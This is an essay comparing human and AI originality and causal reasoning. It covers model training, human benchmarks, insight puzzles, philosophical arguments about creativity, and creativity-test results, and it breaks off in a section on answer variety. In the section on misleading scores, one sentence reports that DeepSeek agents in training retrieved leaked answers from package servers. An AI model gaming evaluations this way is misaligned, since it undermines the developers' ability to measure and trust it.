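# Can AI systems match human out-of-the-box thinking and causal reasoning?

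## What is being claimed, and against which humans

Researchers have argued since the 1950s about whether machines can think as people do. Since the spread of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of that argument has been about two human abilities. One is original thinking, loosely called thinking outside the box, which means having ideas that are both new and good. The other is causal reasoning, which means working out what causes what, and what would happen if someone changed something. A common view is that people still have an advantage over AI in both, and that larger models will not remove it.

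Some academics defend versions of this view. The psychologist Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, uses three stories to describe abilities that children have and current AI lacks. The philosopher Zappulli goes further in *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity*. Drawing on the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, he argues that AI cannot be creative at all, because creativity means seeing reality in new ways and this requires a living body.

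The common view packs together three claims:

1. People are more original than AI systems.
2. People reason better than AI systems about cause and effect.
3. Larger models alone, without new methods, will not catch up with people.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. If a system were excellent at tracing the cause of an engine failure but wrote stale short stories, the first claim would hold and the second would fail. The third is a forecast about one way of improving AI. People who rely on it often move from "size alone won't do it" to "AI won't do it", which follows only if developers do nothing except enlarge their models. They already do more than that. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of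 use. So people could lose both advantages even if the third claim is true.

### How developers build a language model

A neural network consists of many connected, simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and the parameters together determine what the network does with any input. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes a probability for every token that might come next.

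In pretraining, the first stage, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge amount of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that actually came next would have had higher probabilities. Formally, the algorithm reduces the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the network gave it. Each token adds almost nothing to this average if the network gave it a probability near 1, and a lot if the probability was near 0. Nobody enters facts or rules by hand, but the network will be better at continuing "the glass fell off the table and" if its parameters somehow register what happens to falling glasses. Researchers dispute how far that amounts to knowledge of causes.

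DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens of text, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, first on worked examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, called a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. The reward may come from human ratings or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models this way for mathematics, coding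 and other areas, then trained a single model to imitate them all. After reinforcement learning, it is misleading to describe a model as only an imitator of human text, because it has also learned by trial and error, and a reward can favour a solution that no person wrote down.

Reinforcement learning also produced reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that responded immediately answered "a sugar cube", with the explanation that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, and answered "a coffee bean".

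*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an effort setting, from 1 to 100, that adjusts the length of the model's working. During training, DeepSeek reduced the reward for long working, with a smaller reduction at higher settings, so that the same model can answer briefly or at length. Longer working can partly make up for a smaller model. DeepSeek found that the smaller of its two V4 models did about as well as the larger on reasoning tasks when it was allowed longer working.

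An agent is a language model with tools, such as web search or the ability to run code. Software carries out the actions specified in the model's output and feeds the results back as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. An agent can therefore try something and use the result, which a model answering from memory cannot do.

The "AI" in a claim such as "AI cannot reason about causes" may be a chatbot answering immediately, a reasoning model at full effort, or an agent that can run its own experiments. A result about one may not apply to the others.

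### Which humans

The term "human" is just as vague. The comparison may be with the average person, a trained expert, the best person alive at the task, or a large group pooling its efforts.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. People and AI systems would take the same tests with the same instructions, answer format and tools, and each system would get a percentile on each of ten abilities. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost everyone. Matching almost everyone in the sample would still not mean matching the best person alive, because no practical sample is likely to contain the full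 range of human ability.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design research experiments, instead compares them with experts. The 24 experts were researchers with direct experience of the tasks who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field before starting. At least two attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant, and the best human attempt became the standard. That standard is higher than a typical expert's performance, so an AI that falls slightly short of it may still be better than most people who do this work professionally.

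Many published comparisons are much less careful. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that "human level" often means the average score of people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators and crowd workers. An average also hides the spread, and a system can exceed typical people while remaining below the best. Romero and colleagues propose measuring a problem's difficulty as −log p, where p is the share of the world's population who could solve it. With base-10 logarithms, a problem that one person in a hundred can solve is at level 2, and one in a thousand is level 3. The weak point is that p has to be estimated, because nobody has tested the world's population. They ask a language model to extrapolate from existing samples, and their best method had low errors where they could check it.

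Whether AI matches humans at forecasting depends on which humans it is compared with. By October 2025 language models were already predicting events better than the median member of the public, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus and related work. Metaculus also pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the summer 2026 round by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Yet when forecasters were ranked individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, though Metaculus cautioned after the spring round that individual rankings owe more to luck than team scores do. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, scoring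 about 12 points below the professionals.

Comparing AI systems with groups of people, not just individuals, deserves more attention than it usually gets in judging originality. Science and art advance through many people trying different things, so a system could outperform each person individually and still produce less variety than all of them together.

### Today's systems and possible ones

Gopnik's essay is about what AI still can't do, while Zappulli's argument is about what it can never do. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and readers who confuse the two will treat a failed test in one year as proof of a permanent limit.

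Claims about today's AI systems go out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence from before December 2025, said most experts agreed that AI could not solve mathematics and science problems requiring "novel insight". By July 2026, AI had solved the unit distance problem by joining two parts of mathematics in a way that people had hardly tried. The problem, posed by Paul Erdős, asks how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Claims about forecasting have dated too. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says this was probably true when he wrote it, but that AI forecasters are now close to human performance. He had also doubted that language models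 could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, until AI's work in mathematics changed his mind.

A claim that AI can never match humans needs an argument about machines in general, because no list of failures can prove it. If the claim is about results, a single success can refute it. Zappulli's claim is about how an idea arises, so a machine might produce every poem and theorem that a person could and still not count as creative. Burnell and colleagues assess what a system accomplishes, regardless of how. Their standard is more workable for asking whether AI can *match* people, because evidence can settle the question either way, but someone has to fix the test in advance. The title of Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* states the usual complaint. It is fair when critics change the test only because a machine has passed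 it, but sometimes they change it because they have found that the old test measured less than everyone assumed.

### How a score can mislead

In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an August 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that AI research lacks the experimental habits psychologists developed for studying babies and animals, who also cannot explain their own thinking. She offers six principles for researchers. They should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in anything that speaks fluent English, and should doubt their hypotheses and run control experiments. They should also vary the test items, look inside the system for the reason behind a result, distinguish a system's test performance from its abilities, and study and publish failures.

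Mitchell's model case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered sums by tapping a hoof. Many scientists believed he could do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then arranged trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, or in which the questioner did not know the answer, and the horse failed. Hans had been responding to small unconscious signals in people's faces. Mitchell compares this to an AI system that did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers, and still did well when researchers withheld the diagrams, because the wording of the questions alone gave the answers away. She names neither the system nor its date, so the case illustrates a kind of error but is weak evidence about current models.

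Memorised answers inflate scores more directly. Language models train on much of the internet, including published tests and their solutions, so Burnell and colleagues want test items that have never been public. In forecasting, several papers have claimed that AI equals the best humans after testing it on questions whose outcomes were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that a search for background on such questions can turn up the outcome itself. DeepSeek's engineers saw agents in training pull leaked answers from servers that distribute software packages.

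Tests built for people can also mislead when given to machines. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things that lawyers need to do and the exam doesn't check, but a machine that passes may not have those other abilities. Mitchell reports that chatbots can write a coherent short story and then often fail, in odd ways, to answer questions about it, which would be strange in a human author. She borrows the phrase "tyranny of tasks" from the philosopher Shannon Vallor for the habit of treating a job as a list of separate tests. Her example is radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that AI would soon replace radiologists, and ten years later there is a shortage of them.

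Scores can also understate a model's ability. Mitchell's fifth principle covers both the student who knows the material but freezes in the exam and the student who has memorized the solutions. A model may miss a problem because the instructions were vague, the answer format was unusual, or the testers ran it at low effort and without the tools that the human participants had. One attempt proves little, since the same system can give very different results when it repeats a complex task. Low scores under these conditions and high scores on public tests are both weak evidence of what a model can do.

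The human results used for comparison can also be out of date. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The institute had last collected the humans' forecasts in 2024 and used statistical extrapolation to cover the time since, a weakness it acknowledged. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that AI had only matched people who had stopped taking part two years earlier. The objection is sound for ForecastBench but weaker for Metaculus's summer contest, where professionals and bots forecast the same upcoming events and finished almost level.

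## What thinking outside the box means

People usually trace the phrase "thinking outside the box" to the nine-dot puzzle, which psychologists have studied since 1930. Nine dots form a three-by-three square. The task is to draw four straight lines through all nine dots without lifting the pen or retracing a line.

Suppose the dots have coordinates from (0, 0) at the bottom left to (2, 2) at the top right. The first line starts at the top left dot, (0, 2), and runs along the top row to (3, 2). The second runs diagonally down through (2, 1) and (1, 0) to (0, −1). The third goes straight up the left column to (0, 2), and the fourth runs diagonally down through the centre to (2, 0). Two of the three turns, at (3, 2) and (0, −1), are outside the square.

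Typically fewer than 5% of people find this solution within ten minutes, according to Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution*. The traditional explanation is that people see a square and treat its edge as a boundary, although the rules mention none. That explanation seems incomplete, because telling people to cross the boundary helped little when Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba tried it in 1981. People drew lines outside the square and often still failed. *Training for Insight*, by Kershaw and Ohlsson, reports that the instruction worked only alongside hints that gave away part of the answer, such as the first line.

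Kershaw and Ohlsson suspected that people will leave the square but don't like to change direction where there is no dot. They gave 30 undergraduates exercises that required such turns, or lines that crossed. Afterwards, 63% solved a variant of the puzzle, against 37% of a group with no practice. In *The Fallacy of Single-Source Explanations*, Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne found that only 15% of people solved the original puzzle after practising turns on blank paper, compared with about 1% of those who had practised turning on dots. When the training also taught the shape of the solution and explained what each exercise was for, 40% succeeded.

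In *The dynamics of search, impasse, and representational change provide a coherent explanation*, Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich followed what people did once they had drawn lines outside the square of dots. Only half of those without hints went on to solve the puzzle, compared with more than 90% of those who had arrows printed in the dots to suggest a path. Leaving the square makes the search harder unless something narrows it again, because there are a limited number of lines to try inside the square and infinitely many outside it. Even people who know to leave the square can still fail. In an earlier experiment that Ormerod and colleagues describe, 16 of 40 people who said they had solved the puzzle before could not do it again in two half-minute attempts, although 13 of those 16 drew lines outside the dots.

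Thinking outside the box takes two abilities. The first is dropping a limit that nobody imposed, which is the only one the phrase describes. The second is finding something that works among the many options that dropping the limit opens up.

### Candles and water jars

Two other classic experiments show where such limits come from. In the psychologist Karl Duncker's candle problem, a person gets a candle, matches, tacks and a box, and has to mount the candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. Many people never consider this because they think of the box as something that holds matches, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan. Duncker called this functional fixedness, the tendency to see only an object's usual use. People do better if the box is empty when they get it.

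Munoz Rubke (2018), in *Functional fixedness in tool use*, taught people to use tools through reading, video or hands-on practice, then gave them mechanical puzzles. Misleading knowledge of what a tool was for made people get stuck on the simple puzzles but had no effect on the harder ones, presumably because people got stuck on those for other reasons.

In water-jar experiments published in 1942, Abraham Luchins trained people in a habit that kept many of them from seeing other solutions. They had to measure out an exact amount of water using three jars. If jar A holds 21 units, B holds 127 and C holds 3, you can get 100 units by filling B, then pouring off enough to fill A once and C twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). Luchins gave people a series of problems that could all be solved with this formula, B − A − 2C. He then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 with a target of 20. The formula still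 works, since 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. People who had practised the formula tended to miss the shorter method, while people who hadn't saw it easily. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the formula gives 42 and only the shorter method, 28 − 3, works. Many practised people said that such problems had no solution.

Psychologists call this habit a mental set. Luchins found that warning people "Don't be blind" reduced it by about 55%, a much bigger effect than Weisberg and Alba got from telling people to leave the square. This is probably because someone who abandons the formula only has to find one easy subtraction, while someone who leaves the square still has to work out most of the solution.

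Expertise can have the same effect as Luchins's practice problems. Wiley's *Expertise as mental set* (1998) used word puzzles to show that people who know a field well may search only within what they know and miss an answer that lies elsewhere. But people also need knowledge to have good ideas, and Bilalic (2008) calls its role in creativity ambivalent. A language model, trained on more text than any expert could read, might benefit from that knowledge or be more fixed in its approach than any expert.

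### Kinds of creative thinking

In the 1950s the American psychologist J. P. Guilford distinguished divergent thinking from convergent thinking. Divergent thinking produces many different ideas from one prompt, such as uses for a brick. Convergent thinking finds the one answer that fits, such as the word that goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" ("cheese"). The nine-dot puzzle mainly tests convergent thinking because it requires a definite result, although people treat it as the model of creative thought. A long list of odd uses for a brick is no evidence that the person who wrote it could solve the puzzle. Most researchers define a creative product as both original and useful, and counting ideas measures neither very well.

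Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity means working within an accepted set of rules and finding possibilities that others had missed. Transformational creativity means changing the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Boden also distinguished psychological creativity, which requires only that an idea be new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, which requires that nobody has had it before.

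The discovery of non-Euclidean geometry is a hard test for these definitions. One of Euclid's axioms amounts to saying that a line has exactly one parallel through any point not on it. For two thousand years mathematicians tried to derive this from the others. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri assumed it was false and worked out what followed, hoping to reach a contradiction. He proved many strange theorems, found no genuine contradiction, and rejected the assumption anyway. Around 1830 Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai separately published a geometry in which a line has more than one parallel through such a point and the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami connected this geometry with the theory of curved surfaces by treating its straight lines as the shortest paths on a surface that curves like a saddle.

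In Boden's scheme, Beltrami's step was combinational, Saccheri's theorems were exploratory, and Lobachevsky's and Bolyai's work was transformational. Bolyai did not know of Lobachevsky's work, so his idea was psychologically creative even though Lobachevsky published first. Psychological creativity is difficult to establish in a language model because the idea may have been in its training text. Historical creativity is easier to check because one can search the literature.

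The boundary between exploring and transforming depends on which rules are meant. Lobachevsky changed the rules if they are Euclid's axioms, but he was exploring if they are the rules for constructing any consistent system of axioms. Changing a rule is also not difficult in itself. A simple program could negate every axiom in mathematics, though nearly all the results would be contradictory or dull. Saccheri had made the crucial change a century before Lobachevsky but didn't see that what followed was worth keeping. A machine would have to match Lobachevsky's judgment about what to keep, much more than his change of rule.

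### Whether machines only recombine

In *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), Jonathan Swift imagined a professor with a machine for writing books. Pupils turn handles to shuffle words mounted in a frame, and copy down any fragments that make sense. *On Creativity* (Cerella, 2026) opens with this machine, and many people suspect that AI works in much the same way. They argue that a machine can't be creative because it can only recombine what people have put into it, and recombination is not creativity. This argument gives people an advantage only if they do more than recombine.

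Swift's machine could not tell sense from nonsense, so the pupils did all the selecting. A language model does much of the selecting itself, because training has made some continuations far more probable than others. That doesn't show that a model is creative, but "recombination" now covers both blind shuffling and highly selective search, and much of the argument's appeal comes from treating recombination as blind shuffling.

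The premise that recombination is not creativity is wrong if it is about words or symbols. Every English novel recombines 26 letters, and Lobachevsky stated his axiom in words that geometers already had. The premise is also doubtful if it is about ideas. Joining distant ideas is one of Boden's kinds of creativity, and AI's solution to the unit distance problem was new even though it joined two existing parts of mathematics. Counting only transformational creativity as creativity is a respectable position, but it would also exclude most human scientists and artists.

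Zappulli grants that if creativity consists of combining ideas one already has, it is easy to conclude that language models are creative. He rejects that conclusion because he denies that human creativity works this way. He attributes the combining view to Boden, though his summary fits her combinational kind of creativity better than her transformational kind.

Both sides make their weakest case when explaining how thinking outside the box works. Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, proposed that people who are stuck make progress by changing how they represent the problem, either by relaxing a constraint or by breaking a familiar unit into parts. Ormerod and colleagues think people get new ideas mainly from their own failed attempts. Someone who has tried two nine-dot lines at a right angle, and then two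 at 45 degrees, may notice that the angle can vary and start varying it on purpose. They tested this with a version of the puzzle that allows only three lines, so that people run into trouble after the first line. Of the people who began with this version, 35% solved it, and 42% went on to solve the usual puzzle. Of those who began with the usual puzzle, 12% solved it. Some of the gain on the usual puzzle may have come from seeing the three-line solution, which the experimenters revealed before people moved on.

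Nothing in this account is obviously beyond a machine. Banks, Ormerod and colleagues built a computer model of people attempting the nine-dot puzzle (*Modelling insight*). It searches for moves within its first representation of the problem and has a separate mechanism for expanding the search when those moves are not enough. The model covers only one puzzle, and its designers supplied the mechanism, so it is far from general originality, but it does show that a program can move beyond its first representation of a problem. *Modelling insight as a creative domain* (Ormerod and Ross, 2024) still lists how people generate new understanding as an unanswered question, and the evidence does not yet settle whether they do more than recombine existing ideas.

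Some philosophers look outside the mechanism for the difference between human and AI creativity. According to Zappulli, Immanuel Kant held that explanations work by rules and that creativity is what rules cannot capture. This would rule out creativity in computers, but also in brains if they obey the laws of physics. *Original Creativity, Associative Creativity, and AI*, an essay from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, says that original creativity depends on conscious experience and intentional decisions, and that AI lacks both. It concedes that people also have trouble recognising original creativity in one another, because nobody can share another person's experience. If so, the difference might never show in the work, and it would give people no advantage at producing new and valuable ideas.

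### Whether creativity needs a living body

Zappulli's argument starts with a story in the *Zhuangzi*. Huizi receives a gourd that weighs more than 100 pounds. He tries it as a water container, but it is too heavy to lift. He splits it to make a ladle, but it is too big to scoop with, so he destroys it. Zhuangzi asks why he didn't float on the rivers and lakes in it. Huizi had considered only the uses that his culture assigned to gourds, an example of what Duncker named functional fixedness more than two thousand years later.

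Zappulli draws a theory of perception from this and other passages. In this theory, the world has its own structure, but that structure does not fully determine how we represent it, much as one inkblot can look like several things. This leaves room for new ways of seeing, which he considers more basic than combining concepts. The living body matters because it interacts with the world and tries out different ways of grasping it.

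Some evidence suggests that movement helps people escape a mental limit. Spiridonov, Loginov and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Motor Activity in Insight Problem Solving*, had people draw their nine-dot attempts with a finger on a tablet, and timed the movements and pauses. They concluded that planning a line while drawing it, as well as beforehand, helps people get past the square, but the evidence is indirect because they inferred the planning from the timings. They also describe an experiment in which people had to connect two hanging strings. People who had first swung their arms were more likely to turn one string into a pendulum, while those who had stepped on and off a chair were more likely to climb on the desk. Spiridonov and colleagues point out that swinging the arms may simply have suggested the idea of a pendulum, which a sentence could also do.

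Even if the body contributes, these experiments show only that people use their bodies to find ideas, which doesn't mean that nothing else could find them. Zappulli also needs to explain why the body must be alive. A robot can handle objects, and a software agent can try an action, see it fail and try another. If interaction is what matters, some machines already have it. In *Ingressing Minds*, Levin (2026) rejects any sharp division between organisms and machines, but because he thinks minds belong to a realm of non-physical patterns. That is a much stronger claim than this objection requires.

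The best reply to Zappulli is in the story. Huizi lifted, split and handled the gourd but found no use for it, while Zhuangzi solved the problem from a verbal description. Zappulli could answer that Zhuangzi was drawing on a lifetime of experience with rivers, boats and things that float. That is plausible, but the dispute is then about how someone learns what floats, and whether a system could learn it from text.

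## People and language models on creativity tests

Researchers most often compare people with language models on two tests of divergent thinking, the Alternate Uses Task and the Divergent Association Task. Both take only a few minutes. Zhuangzi's use for the gourd would earn points on the Alternate Uses Task.

### The two tests

In the Alternate Uses Task, people list unusual uses for a common object. For a brick, "build a wall" would score low and "grind it into red pigment" would score higher. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) describes three ways of scoring originality. Judges can rate each idea, researchers can group different wordings of the same use and count how rare each use is among everyone's answers, or a program can measure how far the idea is in meaning from the object. None of these is ideal, because judges disagree, rarity depends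 on who else took the test, and nonsense can score well on distance in meaning. Chatbots add another problem, because a longer list is more likely to include a rare use and a chatbot will list as many uses as the tester asks for.

Jay Olson and colleagues published the Divergent Association Task in 2021. People name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, in all their meanings and uses, without using proper nouns or technical terms. A program scores the first seven valid words, so the test needs no judges.

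The program takes each word's meaning from GloVe, a system that turned 840 billion tokens of web text into a list of 300 numbers, called a vector, for each word. Words that appear in similar company get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and the distance between two words is 1 minus that cosine. Seven words make 21 pairs, and the score is 100 times the average distance:

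score = (100 / 21) × Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)), summed over the 21 pairs

For example, a list could have three words with these invented vectors: cat (4, 3, 0), dog (3, 4, 0) and algebra (0, 0, 5). The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. Each length here is 5, so the cosine for cat and dog is (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96, and their distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Algebra is at right angles to both, so its distance from each is 1. The average of the three distances is 0.68, which is multiplied by 100 to give a score of 68. If volcano (3, −4, 0) replaces dog, all three distances are 1 and the list scores 100.

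In a real test, one pair of similar words matters less. If two of the seven words are at a distance of 0.2 when 0.8 was possible, the score drops by about 3 points. Most people score in the 70s or 80s. The score doesn't measure whether the words are useful, so the test covers only half of the usual definition of creativity.

### How people and models score

On the Alternate Uses Task, chatbots scored higher than people on average by 2023. *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023) compared 256 people with three chatbots. People gave poor ideas more often than the chatbots did, but the best human ideas matched or beat the chatbots' best. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* describes a replication by researchers who thought the original instructions and time limit were unfair to people.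 With the original procedure, the chatbots led even when only each participant's best idea counted. With better instructions and more time, people's best ideas improved and that lead was no longer statistically significant. The chatbots had the higher average under both procedures.

Results on the Divergent Association Task conflict. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) found that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did better than people given the same instructions. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* (Wang, Huang, Shen and Uzzi, 2024) found that models were no more creative than people on average, and that people did better at the top of the range. According to *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), that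 study covered 9,198 people and 215,542 model answers, and people had a slight lead on average. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in 2026, but a first version appeared in September 2024, so many of the models it tested are probably more than two years old.

The largest human sample is in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), which compared scores from 100,000 English speakers, balanced by age and sex, with scores for 500 answers from each model. In the main comparison, GPT-4 beat the human average, Google's GeminiPro roughly matched it, and the other models fell below it. A later version, GPT-4-turbo, did worse than GPT-4. The researchers then added models released up to June 2025. Several beat the human average, but none reached the average of the top half of people, and the top tenth of people scored higher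 still.

If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half of people is at about the 79th percentile, so a model could beat three people in four and still fall short of it. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also chose the top half using the same scores that they then averaged, which raised the average by favouring people who happened to have a good day. The models got no such boost, because all of their answers counted.

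The wording of the request also affected scores. Every model scored lower when asked for any ten words, which suggests that the models had been responding to the request for different words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both improved when told to vary the words' etymology. They did worse when told to use opposites, because opposites such as "light" and "darkness" appear in similar sentences.

GPT-4 also scored higher at a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. At the highest temperature it averaged 85.6, which beat 72% of the 100,000 people. That percentage depends on which people are in the sample. Hubert and colleagues' participants averaged 76.95. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, give an average of 78.26 for Wang and colleagues' participants. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in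 Divergent Creativity*, pooled 26,585 people from 159 countries or regions and got 80.86. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, 85.6 would beat about 92% of the first group, 86% of the second and 76% of the third. The lowest and highest of these human averages are almost 4 points apart, which is more than the gap between people and models in some of these studies. Some of that difference may come from scoring, since not every study scores exactly seven words.

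Newer models seem to score higher than the average person. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (May 2026), Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues tested 55 models and reported mean scores of 81.1 for models and 78.4 for people. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest. The older finding that the best people beat every model needs to be retested with models like GPT-5.4 and a fairer way of picking the best people.

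People had a clearer advantage in creative writing, at least over early models. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small model called Vicuna for haikus and film synopses. Human writing ranged more widely in meaning than GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's. The human writers probably had more practice than the general public, and some of their lead in haikus may have come from ignoring the convention that a haiku is about nature.

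### Whether the tests measure creativity in a machine

The evidence that these tests predict creative work is weak even for people. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues note that scores on the Divergent Association Task correlate with scores on the Alternate Uses Task at between 0.32 and 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They also note that Alternate Uses scores correlate with people's own reports of creative achievement at only about 0.2, so they account for about 4% of the differences between people in reported achievement.

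A machine can also score well without being creative. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues wrote a short program that picks words using the distances between their vectors, and it averaged 94.1, far above both people and language models. A language model might have memorised a list of distant words, learned something like this program, or developed a real ability to connect distant ideas. Only that ability would be likely to help it write a story, but the score can't be used to tell which of the three produced it.

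So they checked which tests predict how models do on seven benchmarks of creative work, and whether any test predicts something that general ability does not. To answer the second question, they removed from each benchmark's scores the part that MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, could already predict, which can leave very little. One of the writing benchmarks correlates with MMLU-Pro at 0.87, so even a test that predicted that benchmark perfectly would correlate with the remainder at only √(1 − 0.87²), or 0.49.

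The Divergent Association Task was the best predictor, correlating with all three writing benchmarks (0.49, 0.76 and 0.61), and the link held after the correction for general ability. The Remote Associates Test, which asks for the one word that connects three others, mostly measures general ability. It also predicted writing, but the link was no longer significant after the correction. No test predicted every kind of creative work, and none significantly predicted how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same request many times.

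The result for writing is weaker than it looks, because AI models judged the writing on two of the three benchmarks. The third, where human users voted, had the lowest correlation, 0.49. If models and people judge stories by different standards, a test could predict models' ratings better than people's.

Language models and people judge creativity by somewhat different standards. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, asked six models to rate the importance of 26 standards people use to judge creativity. On average, the models rated 17 of them as important. They agreed with people most about novelty and least about context, such as whether a product has a known brand or is in fashion. Three trained people and the six models then rated 1,103 ideas, and their averaged ratings correlated at 0.50. GPT-4.1 mini,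 one of the two models with the broadest standards, came closest to the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.52. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had the narrowest standards, were at 0.41. These are mostly small, cheap models, so stronger ones may agree with people more.

A model's creativity ratings can differ from people's without being worse, though. In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues gave 1,195 people descriptions of products from the fundraising site Kickstarter, with or without information about their market and reputation. The information changed people's ratings of how creative a product was but barely affected the models' ratings. The models' ratings may leave out part of what people mean by creativity, or they may just reflect the idea itself.

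### How a model can score well and still repeat itself

Both tests score one answer at a time, so they cannot detect a model that gives everyone the same good answer. A model that always replied with the same excellent list of ten words would get a top score every time, but a thousand attempts would produce only ten different words. A thousand people would produce far more different words, even if each person's list were slightly worse.

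Language models often repeat the same words from one answer to the next, which their creativity scores don't reflect. GPT-5.4, which scored highest of the 55 models that Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues tested, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "justice" in all 40 of its answers. In the Montreal study, more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists contained "ocean" and 70% of GPT-4's contained "microscope", while the most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4% of them.

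Much of this repetition occurs because a language model starts each new conversation with the same probabilities for the next word and no memory of its earlier answers. If one word is much more likely than the rest, it will keep coming up. A person who took the test forty times would remember the earlier lists and get bored.

Instruction training adds to the problem. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues compared five base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The training raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4, but cut the number of different words a model used across 40 answers from 296 to 97. The drop in variety makes sense if the training rewards each answer separately, because a model that has found a high-reward answer gets no extra reward for giving a different one next time.

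Raising the temperature counteracts this by flattening the probabilities. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the first is four times as likely as the second. At a temperature of 2, it is only twice as likely. But flattening also raises the chance of words that make no sense.

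Comparing forty answers from one model with answers from forty people helps show how models could affect a society's supply of ideas, because millions of people put their questions to the same few models. It is not a fair test of whether a model can think like one person.

### Variety in groups

Azad and Baten made that comparison for short stories, slogans for a smartphone and alternate uses of objects. The human answers came from 87 story writers, 95 slogan writers and 109 people who listed uses. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 50 answers for each task. To measure how much the answers varied, Azad and Baten calculated the average similarity between two answers from the same source, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted it from 1. They then divided the models' result by the people's. A ratio of 1 would mean that a model's answers vary as much as people's.

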